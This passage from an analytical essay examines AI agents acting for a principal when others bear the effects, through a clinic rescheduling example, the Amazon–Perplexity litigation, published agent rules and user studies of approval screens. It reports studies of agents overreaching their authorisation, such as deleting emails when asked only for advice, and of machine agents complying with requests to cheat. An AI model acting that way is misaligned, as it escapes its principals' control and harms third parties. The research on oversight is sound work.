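The password example involves the hospital as well as the patient, because the hospital runs the portal and may forbid automated access. Courts in California have been considering a similar question. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there on the user's instructions. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar state law. Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that using it broke Amazon's terms of service.

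Amazon succeeded at first. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a central question was whether the user's consent was enough or Amazon's terms took priority.

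The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the order on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under either anti-hacking law, because the user had accessed Amazon's computers and the assistant was only a tool. The decision depended heavily on how the software worked. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the assistant took screenshots on the user's machine and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers sent back instructions. Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. A court could rule differently on an agent that was designed differently or that the company controlled more.

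After the August ruling, an agent may still need more than a user's permission. The court decided who had "accessed" the site under two statutes, and it left contract and tort claims open. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman comments on McCarthy (2026) and points to a footnote that leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms for users. He is concerned that people might face legal trouble for ordinary browsing if every website could set such conditions, but he also asks why the law should not support Amazon's clear refusal.

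On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity's assistant out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then relied more on its terms. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September. Users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent broke conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

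That lawsuit is ongoing, and no court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity needs Amazon's permission. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had cut part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

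In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, Amazon wants a property rule. An injunction would let it keep the assistant out until the two companies agreed on terms, whereas damages would only compensate it afterwards. Blocking an agent by technical means has much the same effect without a court. When the Ninth Circuit vacated the order, Cooley notes, it also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak and abstract. A party that cannot show much harm may therefore fail to get an injunction, even if it later wins on its claim.

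The clinic can avoid most of this uncertainty by asking the hospital whether its agent may use the portal. If the patient agrees and the hospital refuses, a receptionist can phone the hospital for the date.

### What published rules require

Developers and regulators have begun to publish rules on when an agent should stop. Most of these rules resemble the cost test. They give people other than the user some protection from harm but little say in what happens to them.

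Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, setting out the values and behaviour it wants from them. Under the constitution, Claude takes instructions from three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid losing time waiting for a human where it can, for example by making its choices easy to reverse and continuing with other work. But it wants Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, when pausing for a human is most likely to be worth the time.

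Anthropic also says Claude should care about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. It should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. When an action might do harm, Claude should weigh consent along with how likely and severe the harm is and whether anyone can reverse it. A patient's refusal would therefore weigh against acting, but her consent is not required in every case.

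OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. A September 2025 revision added guidance that, for high-stakes work by agents, the user and the assistant should share an understanding of which side effects are acceptable and when the assistant must pause for approval. People outside the conversation do not help set these limits, though they have other protections, including privacy rules and a general aim of preventing serious harm to users or others. The clinic manager could accept a delay to a patient's assessment as a side effect, and the patient would depend on the general rules about harm.

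Singapore released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, when neither the European Union nor the United States had a comparable framework, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026). Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* dates version 1.5 to 20 May. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which publishes the framework, tells organisations to assess an agent's risks by the scope and reversibility of its actions and by how autonomous it is. IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It gives sending a message as an example of an irreversible action, so the clinic's forty messages would qualify.

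When the Singapore framework covers people other than the user, it mainly addresses how errors might harm them. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Supporting the Safe Adoption of Agentic AI* notes that the framework's examples of risk include an appointment on the wrong date. Under the framework, organisations should also tell end users what an agent can do. That would help a patient who chats with the clinic's agent more than one who only receives a new date. A checkpoint gives the organisation a chance to catch the error, but it does not require the organisation to ask the patient.

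The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a more detailed scheme, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), with financial and technology companies on 3 July 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution, where the system must declare, authorise and assess the action before it goes ahead. A human does not review every action, and Fintech News Singapore reports that the scheme covers when to trigger human review for agents that may start payments, submit trades or approve credit applications. SAFR is a proposal, and Baker McKenzie stresses that it is not regulatory guidance.

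SAFR enforces the financial institution's own limits, which Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes as mandates, policies and risk boundaries that institutions set in advance. If a bank's agent refuses a loan, the checkpoint can confirm that the refusal follows the bank's policy, and its records can support a later review. The bank's policy determines whether the applicant has any say before the agent acts.

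Under each of these four sets of rules, the request for approval normally goes to someone on the principal's side. A clinic that wants its patients to have a say would have to add that requirement itself, for example by telling the agent never to move a pre-operative assessment without the patient's agreement. The manager could easily give this instruction to Claude or an OpenAI model, add it to the checkpoints Singapore recommends, or, if she ran a bank, write it into the policies SAFR enforces.

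## Verifying the instruction and what it claims about other people

Suppose the manager does tell the agent never to move a pre-operative assessment without the patient's agreement. On Wednesday morning, a message arrives from her account: "Every patient has been told. Go ahead." The clinic needs answers to four questions before the agent acts on it:

1. Did the manager send the message?
2. Does she have authority over what she is asking for?
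3. Does her instruction cover the action the agent is about to take?
4. Is what she says about the patients true?

Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. The manager may be wrong about the patients even if she sent the message herself, and an intruder using her account could happen to be right about them.

### Who sent the instruction, and with what authority

The manager's login is reasonable evidence within the clinic that she sent the message. It is less useful to the hospital, which may receive a request from an unfamiliar agent that claims to work for her. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for outside organisations to check such claims. It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one service through another or let a calendar app read their flight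 bookings.

The proposal uses three digital records, called tokens:

- The user's ID token comes from an identity provider and contains information about the human.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe what it is able to do.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and authorises this agent to act for this user. It can limit what the agent may do, and should say when the permission expires or how to revoke it.

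If the clinic's agent needed to ask the hospital for three operation dates, the process would go like this:

1. The manager logs in with the identity provider, which could be the clinic's own staff login system.
2. She registers the agent there.
3. She signs a delegation token that lets the agent request the dates of three named patients until five o'clock.
4. The agent presents its tokens to the hospital.
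5. The hospital verifies them with the provider, checks that the request is within the limits, and decides whether to answer.

The hospital can now tell that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent works for and what that person has permitted. This protects patients as well as organisations. In one of the paper's examples, a physician's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it could do everything a physician can, but the agent reads only text and ignores a specialist's video assessment. If the agent's token had listed that limitation, the portal could have prompted a human to watch the video.

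South and colleagues suggest that the user describe the agent's limits in ordinary language, a language model translate them into formal rules, and the user review the result. They prefer rules about resources, such as files and databases, because software can enforce "read these three records" far more reliably than "do only what is needed". They acknowledge that users may miss a mistake in the translation, and that an identity provider could track which services an agent visits.

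A valid signature shows that the manager gave the agent a permission, but not that she was entitled to give it. The clinic's staff directory and internal rules can establish whether she controls the clinic's diary. Only the hospital can confirm whether she may see its surgical list. No staff record could show that she has authority over the patients' own claims.

A signature does not make a statement true. If the manager signed the statement "all forty patients agreed" in a token, the hospital could confirm that she signed it and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the patients had agreed. A statement signed by a patient herself could be better evidence. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials, a web standard that lets any person or organisation sign claims about someone, and a patient could use one to state which change she accepts. With only three patients to ask,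 however, the clinic would find it easier to phone them.

### Does the instruction cover the action?

An agent with a genuine instruction from the right person can still overreach, meaning it does more than the instruction asked for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. The deleted messages were only promotions and Emily lost nothing of value, but the agent still overreached because she had asked only for advice.

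Zhang and colleagues built a test called AuthorizationBench to measure how often agents overreach. They collected 44 real cases of overreach from news reports, online forums, policy documents and research. They described each case as a "contract" with three parts: the instruction, what counts as completing the task, and the particular actions the principal had not authorised. By varying the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent, they expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks. In each task, the agent could do the job properly, but no technical barrier stopped it from overreaching. A simulated principal answered the agent's questions and refused any proposal outside the contract, but never volunteered a warning.

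The study tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort. Each model also ran in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. The agents overreached in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. The lowest rate was 10.5 percent, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6 percent, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

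Several other results matter for anyone who relies on an agent to respect an instruction:

- Overreach was almost as common at high reasoning effort (19.1 percent) as at low effort (19.3 percent).
- Agents completed the task in 6,327 runs, and 1,209 of those included an unauthorised action. A finished job is therefore poor evidence that the agent kept to its instructions.
- In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 17.9 percent of runs when the unauthorised action would do direct harm, such as a privacy breach, and in 20.8 percent when it would not. The difference was not statistically significant.
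- In 87 other pairs, agents overreached more under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than under malicious ones (17.6 percent). One ordinary pressure is a person without authority who makes an extra step sound reasonable. At the clinic, this could be a colleague who writes, "You may as well clear Friday too."

Asking the principal may help prevent overreach. Agents asked before finishing the task in 31.8 percent of runs, and overreached in 14.0 percent of those, compared with 21.6 percent of the rest. The link remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, but they do not claim that asking caused the difference. Their simulated principal always knew what it wanted and never got tired of questions, and the clinic cannot expect the same of its manager. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overreached and asked something, it asked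 only after it had first overreached.

The overall rate could be too low, because the test counts only actions listed in the contract. It might also differ for longer jobs, since each run was limited to five minutes and 35 steps. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the results and agreed with a human about overreach in 97 of 100 sampled runs. In one of the other three, a principal had asked the AI agent to send her performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The human considered this overreach, but Claude did not. People could disagree at least as much about what the instruction "Clear Thursday" allows.

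AuthorizationBench measures whether agents stay within what the principal authorised. An agent that moved all three pre-operative assessments on the manager's clear instruction would be within its authorisation whether or not the patients had agreed.

### Why the principal's word may not be enough

The manager could be honestly mistaken about the patients. A receptionist may have told her the messages went out, or she may have looked at last week's list. But she also benefits if the agent goes ahead, and research on delegation gives some reason for caution about that.

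Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a simple game in which a participant sees a die roll in private and reports the number. Each report pays one US cent per point, so reporting a six after rolling a two earns an extra four cents. In the first study, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or had a machine do it. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine:

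| How the participant took part | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95 percent |
| Gave the machine an explicit rule for each roll | About 75 percent |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50 percent |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15 percent |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate and found much the same pattern among those who did. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the lie, for example when they can turn a dial towards profit instead of writing "when I roll a two, report a six".

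In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents in ordinary language, which is how people usually instruct today's agents. The writers judged that 25 percent of their instructions asked for some cheating, while independent raters put the figure at 40 percent. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. About half of the human agents who received a request to cheat fully refused, even though they had a financial incentive to comply, while the machine agents overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

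A receptionist at the clinic might question or refuse to record forty agreements that nobody had obtained. If an agent does that job and accepts whatever the manager says, the clinic loses this check. The experiments involved small payments and die rolls, and nobody in them made false claims about consent. Most people who wrote instructions said they had not asked for cheating. The results support checking important claims, but not assuming that every manager is lying.

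The machine agents in the third study were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced them and may refuse more often. AuthorizationBench tested newer models, but only with honest principals, so it does not show how these models respond to dishonest principals. The findings about what people ask for depend less on the age of the model.

### Five ways to respond to "they have all agreed"

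When the manager reports that patients have agreed, the agent can accept her word, ask for a document, contact the patients, check with someone who keeps independent records, or decline to act. For a patient awaiting surgery, the options compare roughly as follows:

| Option | Cost and delay | Reliability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the manager's word | None | Depends on how she knows and what she gains | The agent learns nothing new |
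| Ask for a document | A few minutes, if it exists | Good if someone made it at the time and the agent can trace it | It may contain details the agent does not need |
| Contact the patient | About £5, and perhaps a day if she is out | The best evidence of what she agreed to | Someone else may pick up the phone |
| Check with an independent record holder | Perhaps hours | Good for operation dates, poor for agreement | Another organisation learns about the change |
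| Decline to move the appointment | Part of the training may not happen | The agent no longer relies on the claim | Nobody learns anything new |

Language models have made documents even easier to forge. Some AuthorizationBench tasks include a forged policy or approval that the agent could detect from clues to its origin. Where possible, the agent should get a record from the system that created it. A message log read directly from the clinic's messaging service is better evidence than a copy pasted into an email.

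Independent records often cover something slightly different from what the clinic needs to know. The messaging service can confirm that a text reached a patient's phone, and the hospital can confirm her operation date, but neither can confirm that she agreed to a later assessment. Their records can still prove the manager wrong. If the service shows that the text to a patient was not delivered, she could not have agreed by replying to it.

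Anthropic distinguishes between gaps in an instruction that Claude can fill by looking something up and questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. In training, the company puts Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing over assuming. Whether a patient has agreed is a different kind of question, because Claude may not be able to look up the answer and the user can't settle it. If an agent pauses only to ask the manager, it will get the same claim again.

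The agent can decline to change the three assessments and still carry on with the rest of the diary. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be open about any part of a task it is not doing, even when it does not give its reasons. If the agent doesn't tell the clinic manager that it left the assessments in place, the manager may think Thursday is empty and send the nurses to the training.

### How much evidence is enough?

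Manson and O'Neill treat consent as something a person communicates, so the agent looks for evidence that the patient communicated it. This evidence is rarely certain, since signatures can be false and callers can mishear a name. How sure the agent should be depends on what would happen if it were wrong.

Let *q* be the probability that the patient really agreed, given the evidence so far, and *L* the loss if the agent goes ahead and she had not. If a phone call costs *c* and would settle the question, calling is worthwhile when (1 − *q*) × *L* is greater than *c*. The agent can stop checking once *q* reaches

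*q*\* = 1 − *c* / *L*

If a call costs £5, the threshold is 75 percent for a routine check, where the loss is £20. It is just over 99 percent for a pre-operative assessment, where the clinic and patient together stand to lose £520.

The manager's word might satisfy the lower threshold but not the higher one. Suppose that, before she writes, a patient is as likely as not to have agreed. If the patient has agreed, the manager always says so. If not, there is a 20 percent chance that she says so anyway, by mistake or otherwise. After her message, the probability that the patient agreed is

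0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83 percent

So her word is enough for a routine check, if the check needs agreement at all, but the agent should call the surgical patient. Even if a document raised the probability to 98 percent, the expected loss would be £10.40, about twice the cost of the call.

The manager's claim is less reliable because it covers all forty patients. If she has a 98 percent chance of being right about each patient, independently of the others, she has only about a 45 percent chance of being right about all forty. Spot checks don't help much. If four of the forty had never agreed, five calls to patients picked at random would miss all four 57 percent of the time, and ten calls would miss them 30 percent of the time. The agent should check each of the three surgical patients and use sampling only for the routine checks.

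Claude's constitution similarly tells Claude, without giving a formula, to give businesses less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm from their instructions grows. It also suggests imagining a thousand people sending the same message and choosing the response that works best across all of them. Some requests are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the harm is small, while others are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand would misuse them. In the clinic example, the thousand senders would include managers who are honestly mistaken. If 50 of them were wrong about a surgical patient, an agent that always took their word would move 50 assessments without agreement.

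In its constitution, Anthropic argues that when someone gets help by providing false context, at least part of the responsibility for the resulting harm shifts to that person. This seems fair between the manager and the agent. But a patient who never agreed still has a claim, however convincing the evidence looked. Even if the agent behaved reasonably, the clinic would owe her an apology and, if possible, her original appointment.

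For the same reason, the formula should only decide how thoroughly to check, not whether the clinic needs the patient's consent.

### Approvals that arrive second-hand

The claim may also reach the agent through other software. Suppose the clinic uses one agent to message patients and another to change bookings, and the messaging agent tells the booking agent, "All forty confirmed." This is a relayed approval, a report from another agent or person that someone has approved or consented.

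Anthropic's constitution covers part of this situation. A Claude model that directs other copies of Claude acts as their operator or user, so it can give them instructions. What they send back is information for it to weigh and lacks the authority of a principal's instruction, as do instructions in emails, documents and search results. If a subordinate agent sends the message "the manager approved this", the agent receiving it can therefore use it as evidence that an approval exists, but the message is not itself the approval.

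Reports of consent can lose accuracy each time they are passed on. If a receptionist, a messaging agent and a summary each have a 95 percent chance of passing on an answer correctly, it arrives intact about 86 percent of the time. Reports can also lose the conditions attached to an answer. Suppose a patient says, "Friday's all right as long as my operation stays on the 14th." The receptionist writes "OK with Friday", and the messaging agent records "confirmed". Nobody has lied, but the booking agent now treats the patient as having accepted a risk to her operation date that she explicitly ruled out.

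South and colleagues describe a step that can catch some misunderstandings early when one agent passes permissions to another. The receiving agent replies with a precise statement of what it understands it may do, and either the user or the first agent approves and logs that statement. But if only the first agent approves it, the log shows that the two agents understood each other but not that the user agreed.

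A relayed approval should come with the name of the person who gave it, their exact words, the time, and the one action they approved. The booking agent could then look up the patient's original reply. If nobody recorded the reply, the clinic has to ask her again.

Reports of a refusal should be treated differently from reports of agreement. Under the constitution, Claude should be wary of unverified text in a user's message that claims to come from the business running the service, but it can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. The clinic can adopt a similar rule, so that the agent stops on an unverified report that a patient objects but needs verification before acting on a report that she agrees. The patient could lose her operation date if the agent acts on a false report of agreement, while stopping for a false objection wastes a phone call.

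### "Every patient has been told"

The manager's message on Wednesday passes the first two checks for the clinic's own diary, because it came from her account and the staff directory confirms that she runs the diary. Her instruction covers moving appointments but does not mention cancelling any, so the agent rules out cancellations.

Her claim about the patients needs more checking, even if the agent doesn't doubt her honesty, because she wrote that they had been told, not that they had agreed. Telling them may be enough for most of the routine checks, if the clinic's policy is to give notice and offer another date. But her own rule for pre-operative assessments requires the patient's agreement.

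Suppose the agent then reads the messaging service's log and finds that someone at the clinic sent 40 texts on Tuesday evening. Four failed, including one to a patient awaiting surgery. All 40 had the same wording: "Your appointment on Thursday will change. We will contact you with a new time." One of the other two surgical patients replied "OK".

The manager had good reason to believe what she wrote, since the clinic had texted everyone. But four people never received the message. The patient who replied "OK" could not have known that her operation might move, so her reply was not agreement to a later assessment.

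The agent reports this to the manager without accusing her of anything:

> The log shows that 36 of the 40 messages arrived. I can offer new times to the 34 patients who received a message and are not awaiting surgery. Three other patients need a second message. I have left the three pre-operative assessments on Thursday because I can find no record that the patients agreed to move them. Could someone call those three patients today?

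The manager's own rule does not allow her to answer for those three patients. She can ask a nurse to phone them, or keep a room open on Thursday morning and run the training around their assessments.

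## What the approver needs to be shown

Once the agent has checked the manager's instruction, it can ask her to approve a plan. She will judge the plan mostly by the information in the request, so whoever designs the request has a lot of influence over her answer. Doctors have similar influence when they ask a patient to agree to treatment, and courts have spent decades deciding what doctors must disclose.

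### What a doctor has to tell a patient

A professional standard lets a doctor leave out a risk if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the omission as proper, while a patient standard requires the doctor to mention whatever a reasonable patient would consider significant. British law has used the patient standard for risks since the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

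Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes and is just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 percent risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not mention this because the chance of serious harm to the baby was very small, and because she thought most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she did not think was in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck. He was deprived of oxygen and developed cerebral palsy.

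The lower courts accepted the doctor's silence because expert witnesses had defended it, but the Supreme Court rejected that approach. Working out how large a risk is takes medical skill, but the patient is entitled to decide which risks to run, so doctors cannot rely on their own customs to decide what to tell her. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second part of this test comes from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye and faced a risk to the other.

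The court added that whether a risk is material depends on its effect on the patient's life and the available alternatives, not on percentages alone. A doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely collecting signatures.

Doctors must also mention reasonable alternatives, but professional opinion has more influence over which ones count as reasonable. As Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* explains, the Supreme Court held in *McCulloch* (2023) that accepted medical practice determines this. At the clinic, a doctor should similarly decide which appointments can safely wait, but the manager should see every option the doctor considers safe.

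Montgomery's doctor withheld information because she expected it to change her patients' decisions, which is good evidence that it was material. A designer makes the same mistake by leaving operation dates off the approval screen because managers who saw them would refuse too often.

### When someone else bears the risk

The *Montgomery* test is designed for cases where the person told about a risk is also the one who bears it. A reasonable person in the clinic manager's position might attach significance to staff time and complaints, but much less to a stranger's lost day of work. To protect patients, the screen's designer should ask what a reasonable patient would consider significant and show that to the manager. This extends the test beyond what the Supreme Court decided.

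Under *Montgomery*, a patient may tell her doctor that she would rather not hear about the risks. That exception should not extend to the manager, because the risks fall on other people.

The manager may be tempted to avoid the information anyway. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* describes earlier experiments in which people avoided free information about how their choices affected others, and then chose more selfishly. However, *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* found no sign of this effect in an online experiment. Still, putting patients' losses on the main screen takes little effort and makes them harder to avoid than if they were behind a "details" link.

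British courts have considered what a decision-maker must know about other people's losses in two cases about the Independent Living Fund. The fund gave about 18,000 severely disabled people money, typically £450 to £500 a week, for help that let them live independently, work or study. A minister decided in 2012 to close it, and the Court of Appeal quashed her decision in 2013. Public authorities must have "due regard" to certain equality aims, and all three judges found that the minister had not consciously considered that duty. Two of them also found that her briefing did not adequately convey how badly closure might affect people. The third thought there was just enough evidence that she understood this, partly because she had met many of the groups affected.

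The High Court's *Aspinall, Pepper & Ors v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2014) describes how officials briefed her successor. In an early draft, they warned of "a negative impact on a significant number" of recipients. A week later, they told him in the briefing that most recipients would probably have their funding reduced or changed. They also gave him quotations from recipients, which the senior official thought "pulled no punches". They considered studying 15 to 20 individual cases, but dropped the idea because it would have taken months and produced only hypothetical results.

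The second minister also decided to close the fund. The duty required him to understand the consequences but left him to decide how much weight to give them, so it sets a standard for approval without giving the affected people a veto. A minister must actually have enough information, although he need not investigate every possible detail. The judge rejected an argument that he need only reasonably believe he knows enough.

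The clinic may not be subject to this duty, but the briefings are a useful model for its approval screen. On that model, the screen would name the loss instead of referring to an "impact", and would quote affected people where possible. A rough number can be enough if the manager understands how serious the loss is.

### Four screens for the same request

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how the design of an approval screen affects decisions. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The user has approved the recipient and allowed the tool, but the file contains raw invoice rows. A reviewer can discover this only by connecting the request to an earlier step.

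The study had 80 participants, with 20 assigned to each of four screens:

- The plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact inputs to the tool, such as the file and recipient.
- The log added the user's original restrictions and a full history in time order.
- The consequence screen had the same facts as the log, but connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect.

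Each participant made 12 decisions about tasks involving email and calendars, documents or purchasing, for a total of 960. Half the requests were legitimate and half were unsafe, meaning they broke the user's restrictions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
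| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

With the plain prompt, participants approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Adding information accounted for 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points of improvement between the first screen and the last.

The benefit of organising the same information is less certain. After adjusting for task type and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the screen may have made no difference. It showed no advantage for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of those unsafe requests with the consequence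 screen and 7 of 30 with the log.

The findings also call for caution because the participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and professional reviewers might behave differently. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and did not preregister it. They also measured whether participants enforced the user's restrictions, not whether participants would protect someone the user had forgotten.

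Unsafe requests would be much rarer at the clinic than in the study. If 20 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and the study's approval rates still apply, the consequence screen would stop about 6 more unsafe requests than the plain prompt, but the manager would also refuse about 57 more legitimate ones. At £10 each, those refusals would cost about £570. The screen would prevent about £3,200 of losses if each unsafe request would have cost £520, as with a pre-operative assessment, but only about £120 if each would have cost £20, as with a routine check. The fuller screen therefore makes most sense where someone could lose a lot. The approval rates may not hold, though, because people who rarely see a bad request may stop looking for one.

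### Four principles for the screen

Hossain and colleagues based the consequence screen on four principles, which the clinic could apply as follows:

- Restate what the user asked for, in the original words. The manager should see her own rule about pre-operative assessments. If a patient agreed to Friday "as long as my operation stays on the 14th", the manager should see that condition too.
- Show the exact action. The screen should list the bookings and messages that will change, using the software's records instead of the agent's description. If any of them change after the manager approves, the software should check again.
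- State the combined consequence. Moving a booking and filling later slots are separate steps, but together they make other patients wait longer.
- Let the approver check each claim. A statement that 34 texts arrived should link to the message log, and missing evidence should appear as missing.

The consequence screen describes what will happen and leaves the reviewer to judge whether it is a violation. This works only if the description is accurate. It always was in the study, but in practice software would have to produce it. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, such software detected 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms in 120 legitimate cases. It detected 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when its records were incomplete. At the clinic, the software might miss an operation date recorded only in a referral letter, and the manager would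 then see an orderly screen that left out the most important fact.

### Faster checking and false confidence

An approver can also feel well informed without being any better at finding mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

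In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary trace, a record of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. The agent had usually failed to find the youth price and guessed it, and only half of the participants whose agent guessed noticed. In another task, the log recorded three items in an online basket that contained two, and a participant believed it.

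The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks also differed between summaries, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

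For the third study, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to the full trace, with links to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants used both this screen and the ordinary trace:

- When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen, compared with 271 before.
- Their overall accuracy was 77 percent, compared with 73 percent, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement.
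- When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

The study was too small to measure these effects precisely. The intervals for speed and accuracy are both consistent with no effect, and the interval for false confidence only just excludes it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green ticks may have contributed. The screen repeated the agent's claims even when they were wrong, so a tick could appear beside a requirement the agent had not met.

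*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar gap between activity and understanding among 36 participants. They ran tests and inspected the agent's output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied a lot.

Hossain and colleagues found that confidence matched accuracy somewhat better on their consequence screen than on the log. The two results may differ because the consequence screen showed only true statements and no verdict, while the screen with ticks sometimes showed a tick next to a mistake. If so, the clinic should avoid ticks and write "34 of 37 texts arrived" instead of "Patients notified ✓".

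### Fields for an approval that affects others

The following list is an inference from this evidence. The court cases did not concern AI agents, and neither screen study tested these fields together or measured how much weight approvers gave to other people's losses. An approval screen for an action that affects others should include:

- Who it affects. The screen should identify people with a lot to lose individually and put the rest into groups, including people whom the clinic cannot name.
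- How many people are in each group. An honest estimate is better than leaving out a group because nobody can count it.
- What each person or group stands to lose, from their point of view. Their own words are best if the clinic has them. The manager usually does not need a diagnosis to understand that an operation may be late.
- Whether they know. Receiving a message, understanding it and agreeing to the change are different, so the screen should say which of them the clinic has evidence for.
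- What the clinic can undo, and until when. The screen should also mention effects that remain after the agent reverses its action.
- The alternatives, including leaving things as they are, and how each would change the losses.

These fields belong below the user's original instruction and the exact action. The action should be in plain language because, as Yan notes, people can't tell from a tool's technical name whether it will spend money or delete or publish something. If the agent will send a message, the manager should be able to read it first. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, almost all participants were dissatisfied with a task in which the agent sent an email without showing it to them.

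According to *When Agents Act Unwatched*, involving a human gives no meaningful control if that person sees the wrong evidence or is consulted only after the change has happened.

### Two screens for the clinic

On Wednesday the agent is ready to move the 37 appointments that are not pre-operative assessments. A poor request might look like this:

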